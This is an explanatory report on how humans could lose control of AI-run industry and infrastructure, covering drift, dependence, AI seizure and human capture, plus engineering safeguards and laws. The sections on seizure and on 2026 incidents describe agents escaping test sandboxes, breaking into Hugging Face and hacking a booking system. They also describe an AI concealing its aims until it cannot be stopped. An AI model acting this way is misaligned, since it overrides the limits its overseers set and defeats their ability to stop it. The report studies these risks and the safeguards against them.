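Cotra and Lee partly agree on what to watch over the next two or three years. Cotra would like to see graphs of how fast robot hands are improving and how many humanoids companies make. She also wants to know whether anyone could build an excellent robot hand for $100 million, because that would show whether hands are poor because nobody knows how to make better ones or because better ones wouldn't be profitable. If general-purpose robotics stopped improving, she would push back her forecast for the robot route.

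Lee would look at how many humanoid robots there are, what they can do, and above all how much they cost and how easy they are to repair. A rapid rise in their numbers would suggest he was wrong, even if the robots were mediocre. The evidence so far is mixed, because humanoid production is growing fast but manufacturers publish little about repairs. Google's robot models have also kept improving, so they give Cotra no reason yet to postpone her forecast.

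Lee and Cotra would disagree about a future with many specialised robots and few humanoids. Lee would see it as a sign that people will remain essential, because specialised machines usually need someone to load and fix them. Cotra counts any machine that takes over human work in the chain as progress towards self-sufficiency, whatever its shape. She wants researchers to list what people and robots do at each link, starting with how automated TSMC's plants are, and to track how many people AI could lose without being affected. If Lee is right, that list should show many sites where the number of workers falls quickly and then stays at a handful for years.

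## Four ways control could be lost

When a mine or a power station needs fewer workers, people have fewer ways to stop it, but they could lose control of it in very different ways. Researchers have described at least four routes:

- Drift: companies increasingly make things for other machines, until people can't afford what they need to live.
- Dependence: AI runs linked systems such as power and water, people can't bear the cost of switching it off, and the systems fail together.
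- Seizure: a misaligned AI system turns the factories and robots it already runs against people.
- Capture: a few people with obedient machines rule everyone else, because they no longer need workers, taxpayers or soldiers.

### Drift: an economy that stops serving people

Companies serve people today largely because they need customers and workers. Kulveit and colleagues put consumer spending at around 70 per cent of the American economy, and labour's share of output at around 60 per cent. If AI did most of the work, most wages would disappear, and companies could sell mainly to other companies, which would be buying for their machines.

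Christiano's essay *What failure looks like* describes one way people could lose control. People often can't measure what they want, so they set a target they can measure instead. For example, they want less crime, but they count reported crimes. As AI gets better at meeting such targets, it also gets better at meeting them in ways nobody wanted. Suppose a power company tells its AI to reduce the outages in its records. The AI could replace old cables, but recording short outages as planned maintenance might be cheaper. Today, customers would notice when their lights went out. Christiano worried about a later stage, in which AI systems with targets of their own also produce the reports and advice that people would need to spot the problem.

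Critch's "production web" adds trade between companies. Kulveit and colleagues quote a version he wrote with Stuart Russell, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Companies let AI make more of their decisions because this makes them faster.
2. Fully automated companies prefer to trade with each other, because a supplier that waits for a human manager slows them down.
3. Their trade forms a closed loop. For example, automated mines might supply steelworks, which supply robot factories, which supply the mines.
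4. People can't agree on when to slow this down or by how much.
5. The companies in the loop neither employ people nor sell to them, so they lose no staff or customers when they harm them.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people stay well off, perhaps through shares or government payments, but influence a shrinking part of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy looks rich.

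A hypothetical family gets $60,000 a year from shares and government payments, and spends $20,000 of it on food, housing and electricity. Over 20 years, its income doubles to $120,000, while automated companies expand the economy a hundredfold and bid up the price of land and power. If the family's basic needs now cost $80,000, it still has $40,000 for everything else, and most other goods have become much cheaper. The family lives better, even though its share of the economy has fallen to a fiftieth of what it was. If its basic needs cost $160,000 instead, it can't pay for them, even though its income has doubled and entertainment costs almost nothing.

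For much of this time, people could still change course through strikes, boycotts, taxes or bans, although competition would discourage these measures. People would lose that ability once the loop could run without them as workers or customers and governments got most of their revenue from it. A strike would then cost the companies nothing, and a ban would bankrupt the government.

Kulveit and colleagues also quote a forecast that Critch posted on the forum LessWrong in 2024, while explaining why he had started to work on AI for healthcare. He saw an "additional 50% chance" that humanity would gradually cede control of the Earth to AI in a way that led to extinction, through pollution, resource depletion, war or all three. He placed four-fifths of that probability between 2030 and 2040, and expected the last survivors to die between 2040 and 2050. He assumed that companies would automate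 enough industries to sustain an economy without people, which would require self-sufficient AI. The forecast is one researcher's judgement, and he gives no calculation in the passage to support it.

Societies have some defences against drift. Governments regulate markets, for instance, and public opinion influences governments. But companies can use their money to weaken both defences, as the tobacco industry did. Kulveit and colleagues also expect companies, governments and individuals to have similar reasons to hand decisions to AI, so none of them would be a reliable check on the others.

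Ownership is a bigger problem for the argument. An AI system that obeyed its owner would grow food when the owner was hungry, even if making robots were more profitable. People would starve only if the AI disobeyed its owners or the hungry owned very little. Many people do own very little, and property may not protect the rest. Kulveit and colleagues cite the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, who considered in 2018 whether AI could make necessities unaffordable and leave people too weak to defend their property rights. Relative disempowerment is by far the more likely of the two outcomes because it doesn't require disobedient AI or widespread poverty.

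### Dependence: systems nobody can afford to switch off

People could also lose control of an economy that still serves them, because they can't manage without the AI that runs it. Kulveit and colleagues quote a 2024 paper by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who calls this kind of danger accumulative. AI causes many smaller harms, such as security weaknesses and damage to political and economic institutions, and each one leaves society less able to absorb a shock. Eventually a shock that people could once have survived causes a collapse they can't reverse.

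The danger is greatest where systems are complex and closely linked. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory that small faults in such systems can combine into a disaster even when each part seems to work as intended. For example, an AI system that balances an electricity grid needs a data network, the data network needs electricity, and water pumps need both. If the grid fails for longer than the network's batteries last, engineers can't restart the grid remotely, and without phones they will struggle to organise crews to do it by hand.

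In Christiano's essay, a war, a cyberattack or a natural disaster might set off a similar chain of failures. Automated systems would begin to fail in conditions unlike those in their training, and each failure would make conditions even less like those the other systems were trained on.

People could prevent this by switching the AI off in time, but that gets more expensive as they forget how to manage without it. Suppose engineers suspect that the AI running a region's power and water has a hidden fault that would do $50 billion of damage. If officials compare only the expected costs, they should switch it off when

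probability of the fault × $50 billion > cost of switching off

| Years since the handover (invented figures) | Cost of switching off | How likely the fault must be to justify it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2 billion | More than 4 per cent |
| 10 | $20 billion | More than 40 per cent |
| 20 | $60 billion | Even certainty is not enough |

In year 20, officials would leave the AI running even if they were sure it had the fault. They could spend several years training new staff and then switch it off, but the fault might cause its damage before then. Hendrycks and colleagues expect a similar problem in the armed forces, where a country that removed AI would be weaker than rivals that kept it.

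Modern societies have recovered from very large failures, which is a good reason to doubt that a cascade would be permanent. After the 2025 blackout, Spain and Portugal had power again within a day. But they had trained crews, equipment that mostly still worked, and neighbours with working grids. Hendrycks and colleagues note that transformers can take years to replace, so a failure that destroyed many of them in several countries would be far harder to repair. Even then, people would relearn a great deal because their lives depended on it. A cascade seems more likely to cause a few terrible months than to end civilisation, though many people could die in that time in a city without water or food deliveries.

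### The outages of November 2026

A run of technical failures in the United States in November 2026 led some people to suspect that AI was already causing something like this. The Los Angeles Times' *‘It’s not fine’* (2026) reports that Microsoft's email failed first, and then flights were disrupted across the country. Within days, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, Marriott and a classified network at the National Security Agency (NSA) also had outages.

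Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin told Fox News that "super intelligence" might be contributing. He was repeating an unnamed expert's theory that AI programs able to rewrite their own code might be disrupting older systems. Mullin offered no technical evidence, according to Outlook India's *US Outages 2026* (2026).

The organisations involved gave ordinary explanations. JPMorgan Chase blamed a software bug, Microsoft a hidden defect that overwhelmed its servers, Apple an internal update, and the NSA routine maintenance. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* (2026) reports that neither officials nor the companies have found evidence of malicious AI activity.

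The flight stoppage has the most detailed explanation. FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says* quotes testimony from Bryan Bedford, head of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). On 21 October, a technician from the contractor L3Harris tried and failed to install a router in El Dorado, Arkansas. He tried again on 13 November, unaware that the main fibre-optic line had a fault. When he forced the installation through, a flood of signals spread over a backup copper line and across the network.

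By about 3:30 pm Eastern time, the trouble had reached 17 of the FAA's 22 en route control centres, according to *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling* (Hanson, 2026). Flights resumed at 8:15 pm, but airlines cancelled more than 18,000 over three days.

The FAA's findings are preliminary, and the companies disagree about who was at fault. L3Harris says two types of router were incompatible. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy and the router maker Cisco say the two types can work together if a contractor connects them properly, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump Administration Turns Up Heat on Contractor Behind Nationwide Ground Stop*. None of these explanations involves AI, and Duffy said a new AI tool at the FAA played no part.

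AI may still have contributed indirectly. Senator Mark Warner said that AI now finds security flaws so quickly that companies and agencies are under great strain from having to repair many systems at once. *Wave of global tech outages fuels online cyber-attack conspiracy fears* (2026) reports a similar view among security specialists. This strain could explain why some updates go wrong, but nobody has shown that it explains any of these outages. The Arkansas router was part of a planned replacement of old equipment.

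T.J. Marlin, who runs Guardrail Technologies, told the Los Angeles Times that so many failures in such a short time were unlikely to be a coincidence. Whether he is right depends on how common large outages are. If an average week has two that make national news, and they happen independently, about one week in 60 will have six or more. If the average is one, such a week would happen about once in 30 years. Marlin didn't give a rate, and reporters also look harder for outages after a big one.

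The ground stop is evidence about dependence, even though AI didn't cause it. One bad installation disrupted most of the country's en route centres, and a backup line helped spread the fault. But some radio and radar feeds kept working, and about 3,500 aircraft already in the air landed safely, according to Travel Noire's *FAA Reveals How A Technology Failure In Arkansas Grounded Flights Nationwide* (2026). Controllers could keep the other planes safely on the ground. A water supply can't be safely paused in the same way, because people need water every day.

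### Seizure: an AI that already runs the factories

A misaligned AI system would have much less to overcome if people had already put it in charge of factories and weapons. In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra sketches how that might happen within several years. She expects AI research to pass through three stages: adequacy within about two years, parity about two years later, and supremacy, where people only get in the way, within another year. The systems this research produces could learn physical jobs quickly, so companies would put them to work in mines, power stations and chip plants.

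Cotra thinks that once those industries had also reached supremacy, people would be worse than useless in any physical contest, including a war. Every country would depend on a fully automated military, and taking over the world would be "trivial for AI systems" that tried.

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, describes how rivalry between the United States and China could lead to a loss of control. An American company finds signs that its best AI system is misaligned, but keeps using it because a Chinese rival is only months behind. The system designs a successor that shares its aims, and the successor gives the government such good advice that officials come to trust it. Because each country fears the other, both let AI build robot factories and weapons in special economic zones. The American and Chinese systems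 secretly cooperate through what looks like a peace deal. In 2030, when robots can run the economy without people, the AI kills almost everyone. In the scenario's other ending, the company slows down and switches to AI that people can monitor more easily.

People in this scenario could have stopped the system when they first suspected it, and perhaps while its robots still needed human mechanics. They lose that chance once the AI can supply, repair and defend its own machines, or possibly earlier if it has enough human helpers. A system that understood this would have a reason to behave well until people could no longer stop it, so years of good behaviour in a factory would be weak evidence that it was safe.

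Others warn that AI systems could escape from their developers. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet with a network of hacked computers, IBTimes UK reports. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, thinks such a takeover is unlikely anytime soon. He points out that today's most capable models can run only in massive data centres, so they have few places to copy themselves to, according to Gulf News' *Experts warn rogue-like AI bots could target critical global infrastructure* (2026). Anthony Aguirre, who leads the non-profit Future of Life Institute, thinks an AI system could arrange to run on a cloud provider's computers, where its developer could no longer switch it off.

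Thickstun's point counts strongly against scenarios in which an AI system has to escape, but much less against *AI 2027*, where the system stays where it is because its owners give it the data centres, factories and robots.

A more basic doubt is whether an AI system would have lasting aims of its own and conceal them. Some people who build these systems take the possibility seriously. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, wrote in 2026 that he puts the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10 per cent, according to Hindustan Times. Like Critch's forecast, this is a personal judgement rather than a calculation.

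### What AI agents did in 2026

During 2026, AI agents repeatedly went beyond the limits their developers had set. In the best-known case, OpenAI tested a large number of agents on hacking exercises. Many were supposed to work independently and without open internet access, but the agents found ways to exchange messages and reach the internet. In July they broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, to get information that would help them in the test. *From chatbots to hackers* (Sharma, 2026) reports that around 1,200 agents used the unauthorised message channel and about 700 took part in activity involving Hugging Face. These figures come from an investigation by the research groups METR and Redwood Research.

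Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, calls this a loss of control. According to Hindustan Times, he says the agents also took over a large part of OpenAI's own computing infrastructure.

Others object to calling the agents rogue AI. Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, told Gulf News that the agents did what OpenAI had trained them to do, including communicating with each other, and that security around the test was extremely lax. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade of the security firm SentinelOne called the break-in an example of negligence. Thickstun told Anadolu that AI companies have an interest in making their systems seem powerful. The security expert Bruce Schneier finds the incidents harder to dismiss as publicity, because similar behaviour has appeared in other organisations' tests.

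Russell and Misra may both be right, because one is talking about control and the other about motives. An agent can pursue a goal that people gave it and still be out of their control. The break-in lasted from 11 to 13 July, but OpenAI didn't detect suspicious activity until 19 July. During that time, the company lacked practical control of the agents because it couldn't see what they were doing. But the break-in is only weak evidence that a seizure could happen, since the agents were trying to pass a test rather than hiding aims of their own for years.

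US agencies have since adopted a definition that doesn't depend on motives. In October, the standards institute NIST, the NSA and CISA defined a "control incident" as a significant action by a highly capable agent that breaks the limits set by its task or by human oversight, when neither an operator nor an attacker directed the action. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* says the guidance is voluntary and mainly covers training and testing.

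How often agents break their limits seems to depend heavily on the test. After reviewing 141,006 of its own test runs, Anthropic at first reported three incidents, or about one per 47,000 runs. In tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, agents took unauthorised actions against real projects and people in 10 of 122 runs, or 8 per cent. But the institute had allowed internet access and turned off some safeguards to see what the agents could do, and it found no resulting harm. Neither figure measures how often an agent would misbehave in ordinary use in a factory.

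Some incidents have happened outside tests. Anadolu describes an Australian man who reportedly asked an agent to get him into a full Pilates class. The agent hacked the gym's booking system and cancelled another customer's place. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research organisation, counted 11.3 reported loss-of-control incidents a day in the 30 days to 7 August, slightly above the previous peak of 10.5 in March. The count covers reported incidents, so wider use of agents and more press attention could also have raised it.

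Russell says the loss-of-control events have "so far" happened in cyberspace. The accounts of these incidents include no comparable case involving physical equipment, although a company might not publicise one. The closest result comes from a laboratory that the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton modelled on a manufacturing plant. Townsend's *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (2026) reports that AI models there met every objective in eight hacking scenarios and moved equipment within minutes. But people approved every action that could have had a physical effect, as Eurasia Review's *The Factory Is Still Running* points out, and Booz Allen chose the objectives and the equipment.

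Hackers have already caused physical damage remotely, with no reported help from AI agents. In October 2026, unidentified hackers took control of refrigerators in hundreds of French supermarkets, spoiling food and starting fires, according to the Los Angeles Times. An AI agent with the same access could presumably do similar damage.

### Capture: rule without workers or soldiers

AI that obeyed its owners perfectly would not seize control itself, but it might help a few people take power. Binder argues that governments have had to answer to their citizens partly because they needed taxpayers and soldiers. Rulers with enough oil money can already ignore their people, and he thinks full automation "could make every state a petrostate".

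Some historical evidence supports this argument. Kulveit and colleagues cite research suggesting that governments expanded schooling and political rights partly because they needed skilled workers and motivated soldiers. They also think investment in education helped South Korea and Taiwan become democracies.

A capture could begin in a country where a few officials, generals or company owners control most of the automated industry. As wages disappear, the government gets its money from automated companies instead of workers. It replaces police and soldiers with machines, which don't refuse orders, and uses AI surveillance to find organisers before a protest can grow. Its leaders can then ignore elections or cut public services without much fear of strikes or unrest.

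A strike would lose its force if a government came to depend less on taxing people. For example, a hypothetical government collects $80 billion a year in taxes on people's wages and spending, so a month-long general strike would cost it up to $6.7 billion. After automation, people pay only $5 billion a year and automated companies pay the rest. The same strike would cost the government about $0.4 billion.

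The police and the army are probably the last place where people could stop a loss of control. Kulveit and colleagues point out that even totalitarian states have needed people to staff their security services, and those people can refuse orders or let the government fall. Once leaders can put down a revolt with machines that obey only them, citizens have no obvious way to regain control.

The comparison with oil states is less reliable than it seems. Norway was a democracy before it found oil in the North Sea and has remained one. Political scientists also disagree about whether oil weakens democracy. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo argued in 2011 that dependence on oil and minerals hasn't made countries less democratic over the long run. Michael Ross argued a year later that oil has helped dictators stay in power since about 1980.

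Norway's government still needs Norwegians to staff its hospitals and defend its borders. No government has been able to do without people entirely, so history doesn't show whether democratic institutions would survive if one could. Established institutions would probably help, especially if they set limits before the army was automated.

Binder stresses that none of this is inevitable, because machines that build weapons can also build houses and hospitals. He estimates that within a decade or so of full automation, everyone could have the living standards of a wealthy American. A ruling group could therefore be generous while giving up little. But people would have no way to demand that generosity, or to keep it if the rulers changed their minds.

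In a capture, nearly everyone would lose control of the machines, but humanity as a whole would not, because the rulers would still have practical control as long as the AI obeyed them.

### How the routes combine

| Route | Does it need a misaligned AI? | Does it need robots? | How visible is it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drift | No, though one would make it worse | Yes, before companies can do without workers | Hard to see, because growth looks healthy |
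| Dependence | No | No, because AI can run existing equipment | Hard to see until the systems fail |
| Seizure | Yes | Yes, or people willing to do the physical work | Hard to see until the AI stops obeying |
| Capture | No, and obedient AI makes it easier | Yes, to replace workers and soldiers | New weapons and laws are easier to see than the leaders' plans |

One way of losing control can lead to another. A country that can't switch off the AI in its power grid would struggle to resist a seizure of power. A cascade of failures might give leaders an excuse to take emergency powers and keep them. Leaders who replaced their soldiers with machines would have nobody to defend them if the AI proved misaligned.

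Protection against one route can also make another more likely. In the safer ending of *AI 2027*, people keep control of AI, but a small committee of officials and executives ends up directing the world's most powerful systems. A government that moved all advanced AI into a few guarded data centres would make it harder for an AI system to escape but easier for a small group to take over the country. If many companies and governments ran their own systems instead, no small group could easily control them all, but competition would push each owner to delegate more to AI.

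## Engineering safeguards

Operators of chemical plants, refineries and waterworks have long limited what any controller can do, because people and ordinary software make dangerous mistakes. Most of these limits work just as well when the controller is an AI. But engineers designed them to prevent accidents, and a plant can be very safe even if nobody can change how it runs. Owners who also want to keep practical control have to pay for other measures, such as staff who can run the plant by hand.

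### Limits on what a controller can order

Suppose an AI sets the chlorine level at a waterworks. Engineers can program the plant's logic controller to accept only levels between 1 and 2 milligrams per litre, and to change the level slowly. If the AI sets it to 5, the controller holds the level at 2. Engineers can also add interlocks, which are fixed rules that block an action unless some condition holds. For example, the dosing pump can't start unless water is flowing past it, because otherwise chlorine would build up in the pipe.

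Such rules cover only the dangers that engineers foresaw. Chlorine needs time to kill germs. Suppose water is safe if the chlorine level multiplied by the minutes in the tank is at least 45. At a slow flow, the water spends 60 minutes in the tank, and a level of 1 is enough. At a fast flow, it spends 30 minutes there and needs a level of at least 1.5. An AI that combined a level of 1 with the fast flow would reach only 30, even though each setting was within its limits. Engineers could add an interlock for this combination, but a large plant has too many settings for anyone to check every combination.

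Limits also cost money, because the cheapest settings are often close to them. After a year without trouble at a minimum chlorine level of 1, a manager may lower the minimum to 0.9 to save chlorine, and another good year can justify the next cut. Competitors who accept smaller safety margins make it harder for her to refuse these cuts.

### Separate safety systems

A separate safety system has its own sensors, logic, and valves or switches. Engineers usually build these systems to IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety equipment, or IEC 61511, which applies the same approach to process plants. According to Rausand's *System Reliability Theory*, engineers have to specify both what the system must do, such as close a fuel valve when the pressure passes 20 bar, and how likely it must be to do it.

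The standards set four safety integrity levels (SILs). The ranges below come from a chart by the instrument maker PR electronics. The middle column is for functions that a plant needs at most about once a year, and the last column is for those it needs more often or all the time.

| Level | Chance of failing when needed | Chance of a dangerous failure in any hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1 million |
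| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 1 billion |

For a function that a plant rarely needs, the expected number of accidents follows from a formula in Omron's *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is Determined?*:

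accidents per year = times the function is needed per year × chance of failing when needed

A hypothetical company has 1,000 pressure vessels, and the main controller lets the pressure in each one exceed its limit once every two years. That makes 500 dangerous events a year. If every event that isn't stopped bursts a vessel, the company would expect 500 accidents a year without a safety system and 2.5 with a SIL 2 system that fails one time in 200.

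That chance of failure depends heavily on testing, because a valve can seize without anyone noticing until it has to close. If such faults arise once in 100 years on average and technicians test every year, a fault stays hidden for about half a year. The chance of failure is then 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005, or one in 200. If technicians test only every four years, a fault stays hidden for about two years, and the expected number of accidents rises from 2.5 to 10 a year.

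*SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508-6* (2024), a set of workshop slides, also covers tests that miss some faults. If the yearly tests in the invented example missed a tenth of the faults and the equipment stayed in service for 20 years, the company would expect about seven accidents a year. Tests can require a shutdown, so owners who need to cut costs have a reason to postpone them. The plant may look just as safe for years afterwards.

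### Layers that fail together

The calculation assumes that the safety system is as likely to work when the controller fails as at any other time. This is false if one fault can disable both. If *c* is the share of dangerous events whose cause also disables the safety system, the formula becomes:

accidents per year = dangerous events per year × (*c* + (1 − *c*) × chance of failing)

The table gives the expected accidents per year for the same 1,000 vessels.

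| Share of events with a shared cause | Safety system fails 1 time in 200 | Safety system fails 1 time in 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5 | 0.25 |
| 2 per cent | 12.5 | 10.2 |
| 10 per cent | 52 | 50 |

If only 2 per cent of the events have a shared cause, the company has five times as many accidents as it expected. A safety system ten times as reliable would then prevent only about two accidents a year.

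Two safety layers can fail from the same cause. If both use the same software to read their pressure sensors, one bug can give both a normal reading while the pressure climbs. A supplier that made both could break them with one faulty update. An AI model that wrote the code for both might make the same error about a chemical reaction in each, and if it also wrote the tests, the code would probably pass them.

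The calculated failure probability may not include any of this. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) guidelines for applying its standard include a method for estimating the effect of shared causes, but it covers hardware. For software, engineers mostly follow prescribed working methods instead of calculating a probability.

Having different people write versions of the same software helps less than one might expect, because the versions can fail on the same inputs. In 1986 the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson reported an experiment in which 27 programmers wrote the same program separately. In a million tests, several versions failed on the same input much more often than chance would explain. AI models also tend to make the same mistakes. Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 language models in 2025. On one set of test questions, when two models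 were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. The more accurate models made especially similar mistakes, even if they came from different companies.

A city could still gain a lot by using two suppliers for its pumping stations. A bad update from one would stop only half the stations, as long as the suppliers didn't rely on the same AI model or cloud service. But the city would need two sets of spare parts and two kinds of training, and it would lose bulk discounts. If one supplier's AI were clearly better, the city would also lose money at every station that used the other.

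Convenience can also undo a separation that engineers planned carefully. In 2017 hackers got into the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. The controllers had a physical key that could block reprogramming, but staff had left the key in the position that allowed it.

### Official advice on human decisions

US and partner agencies, including CISA, advised in December 2025 that large language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in industrial plants, partly because the models can invent plausible but false information. Under the guidance, people remain responsible for safety, whatever tools they use.

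For other tasks, CISA advises owners to limit AI's direct control of equipment unless a person is involved in the decisions. Owners should also set thresholds at which a plant switches from the AI to ordinary automation or manual control. At the invented waterworks, for example, the ordinary controller could take over if the chlorine level stayed off target for ten minutes. CISA wants emergency plans to include instructions for bypassing or replacing the AI.

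Since people cannot carefully review a change every five minutes, human approval is most useful for large or irreversible changes. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly by agencies from five countries, recommends that people approve AI agents' high-impact actions and that designers or operators decide which actions those are. If the agent decided, it could avoid review by treating a major change as a minor one.

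The agencies also advise organisations to give agents only low-risk tasks and to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment" ahead of efficiency. They mainly address office IT and refer readers with industrial plants to the December guidance. Both documents are voluntary. An owner who follows them closely may lose much of what the AI saves, as the invented Birch plant did by requiring approval for every change.

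### Limited reach and gradual roll-out

An AI that only gives advice doesn't need a connection into the plant. CISA prefers that the plant send data out without giving outside systems a permanent connection in. A data diode, a device that lets data through in only one direction, can enforce this. An AI that gives commands needs an inbound connection, but engineers can limit what it can change. At a pumping station, they could let the AI set pump speeds but not change the alarm limits, the safety system or the records of its own actions.

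The Australian Signals Directorate gives an invented example of what can happen without such limits. A company gives an agent wide access to its computers so that it can install security updates. A malicious employee asks it to install an update and clean up the firewall logs, which could contain evidence of an attack. The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it.

Access tends to grow because it is useful. A pump optimiser that also receives electricity prices, weather forecasts and repair schedules can save more money, so each new connection has a good business case. A company that refuses these connections may fall behind one that accepts them.

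Owners can also introduce AI in stages. CISA recommends testing it first on separate equipment, then on realistic copies of the plant's hardware, and only then in the plant itself. The Australian Signals Directorate adds that owners should increase an agent's independence step by step and reduce it after failures.

Suppliers can likewise try updates at a few plants before sending them to every customer. Suppose a new version of a control program has a fault with a 10 per cent chance of appearing at each plant each week. If the supplier updates all 200 of its customers' plants at once, the fault will appear at about 20 of them in the first week. If it first tries the version at 10 plants for two weeks, it has an 88 per cent chance of finding the fault, and only about two plants will be affected.

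However, a trial in June won't reveal a fault that appears only in freezing weather. A rival that skips the trial can also offer its customers the savings two weeks sooner. And an urgent security fix may be needed before the trial ends.

### Manual fallback

On 23 December 2015, hackers took over control-room computers at three Ukrainian electricity distributors and cut off about 225,000 customers. Staff went to the substations and closed the circuit breakers by hand, which restored power within one to six hours. The hackers had also damaged devices that carried remote commands, and the journalist Kim Zetter reported in Wired that workers were still operating breakers by hand more than two months later. Experts told her that many American grid control systems had no manual backup.

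The Ukrainian companies recovered quickly because the breakers had manual controls and enough people knew how to use them. A refinery would be much harder to run by hand than a set of breakers.

A manual fallback costs money even when nobody uses it. For example, a hypothetical utility has 20 pumping stations that AI normally runs. Running them by hand requires one person at each station at all times, which takes about 100 people across all shifts. The utility can't pay 100 people to wait, but it can train repair crews, office staff and recent retirees to run the stations when needed.

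| Item (invented figures) | Cost per year |
|---|---|
| Four days of drills for 100 people | $200,000 |
| Spare parts | $150,000 |
| Gauges and hand controls at the stations | $150,000 |
| Total | $500,000 |

Suppose the AI fails for a week about once in 50 years, and without a fallback each failure costs the city $50 million. If the fallback prevents that loss, it saves an average of $1 million a year, twice the $500,000 it costs. But a manager who stays for five years has about a 90 per cent chance of leaving before anyone needs it. If she cuts it, she saves $2.5 million in that time and will probably look like a good manager.

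Some governments have begun to encourage utilities to keep this capacity, mainly because they fear cyberattacks. The Australian Signals Directorate's *CI Fortify* (2025) asks operators to be able to cut vital equipment off from all other networks for three months while keeping critical services running. CISA launched a similar programme in May 2026. Cybersecurity Dive reports that CISA wants operators to be able to work in isolation "for weeks to months", to practise switching to manual control, and to assume that suppliers and telephone networks will be unreliable in a conflict.

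The Australian Signals Directorate's *CI Fortify* (2026) warns that isolation is likely to force staff to do some automated work by hand, and that operators are likely to compete for fuel, chemicals and specialists in a crisis. It recommends keeping a paper copy of the plan and testing the isolation of all vital systems, because testing only some may miss dependencies between them.

A test like this would also show whether a plant can manage without its AI, but only if the AI runs on a supplier's servers. Software that runs at the plant, like Drayton Valley's, could keep working throughout three months of isolation, and the staff would get no practice running the plant without it. To test whether they could, the owner would have to switch the AI off as well.

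### Production designed around workers

Drills cost less if people already use the necessary skills in their ordinary work. *Robots That Look Like Us* (Dégallier Rochat, 2025) recommends collaborative robots, which can work safely beside people. Workers without specialist training can reprogram them, for example by guiding the arm through a new movement. The paper also cites Toyota, whose workers can stop the production line when they notice a problem. Workers who sometimes stop the line know that the control works and what happens next, whereas nobody can be sure of either with an emergency button that has gone unused for ten years.

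She contrasts this with an Amazon warehouse where a handheld scanner shows workers which item to fetch and counts down the seconds they have left. The workers still do the physical job but get little practice in planning it.

Dégallier Rochat argues that giving workers more control makes a factory more adaptable. She says it helped Toyota early in the Covid-19 pandemic, though she notes that the company had to cut production in late 2021. She advises a start-up that specialises in collaborative robots, so she has a stake in the idea.

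Customers have not always wanted such robots. Rethink Robotics, which Rodney Brooks co-founded and which closed in 2018, sold collaborative robots that production workers could easily reprogram. According to a former investor whom Dégallier Rochat cites, companies wanted a cheap robot that would repeat one task. Collaborative robots have to move more slowly for safety, so full automation is usually cheaper for large quantities of one product. Designs that rely on workers have a better chance in factories that make small batches and often change products. Even there, these designs would lose much of their advantage if AI could reprogram robots faster than workers could.

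### What each safeguard protects

None of these safeguards fully protects all four abilities, so an owner who wants to keep practical control needs several of them. Understanding is the hardest to protect, because most of the safeguards limit what an AI does without revealing its reasons.

| Safeguard | What it helps people do | What it does little for |
|---|---|---|
| Command limits and interlocks | Stop dangerous actions that engineers foresaw | Seeing, understanding, managing without the AI |
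| Separate safety system | Stop a fault that develops in seconds; see independent readings | Understanding, managing without the AI |
| Human approval of large changes | See and change what the AI plans to do | Understanding, if reviewers can't judge its reasons; managing without it |
| Limited reach | Stop the AI by cutting a known connection | Seeing, understanding, managing without the AI |
| Gradual roll-out | Learn how a new version behaves; stop it before it spreads | Managing without the AI |
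| Varied suppliers | Manage without one supplier's AI | Seeing; understanding, because staff have to learn several systems |
| Manual fallback | Manage without the AI, and so afford to stop it | Seeing and understanding what the AI does |
| Production designed around workers | See, understand and change everyday work; keep some manual skills | Stopping faults that are too fast for people |

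## Laws, monitoring and political proposals

Owners under pressure to cut costs may skip the safeguards that would let people run a plant without its AI, unless the law requires those safeguards. As of December 2026, few laws come close to requiring them. Most laws that apply to industrial AI aim to prevent accidents, and they allow a plant that nobody can run by hand as long as it doesn't hurt anyone.

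### The EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 puts its strictest duties on systems it classes as high-risk. These include AI used as a safety component in road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires suppliers to build high-risk systems that people can oversee while they are in use. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand what it can and can't do, notice when it malfunctions, override its decisions and stop it safely. Article 26 requires a plant owner who uses such a system to assign oversight to competent, trained people with the authority to intervene, and to keep the system's logs for at least six months. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover.

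These duties largely cover three of the four parts of practical control: seeing what a system does, understanding it, and changing or stopping it. Neither article requires the owner to keep enough staff and equipment to manage without the AI, so the staff of a waterworks could have a legally compliant stop button and still be afraid to use it.

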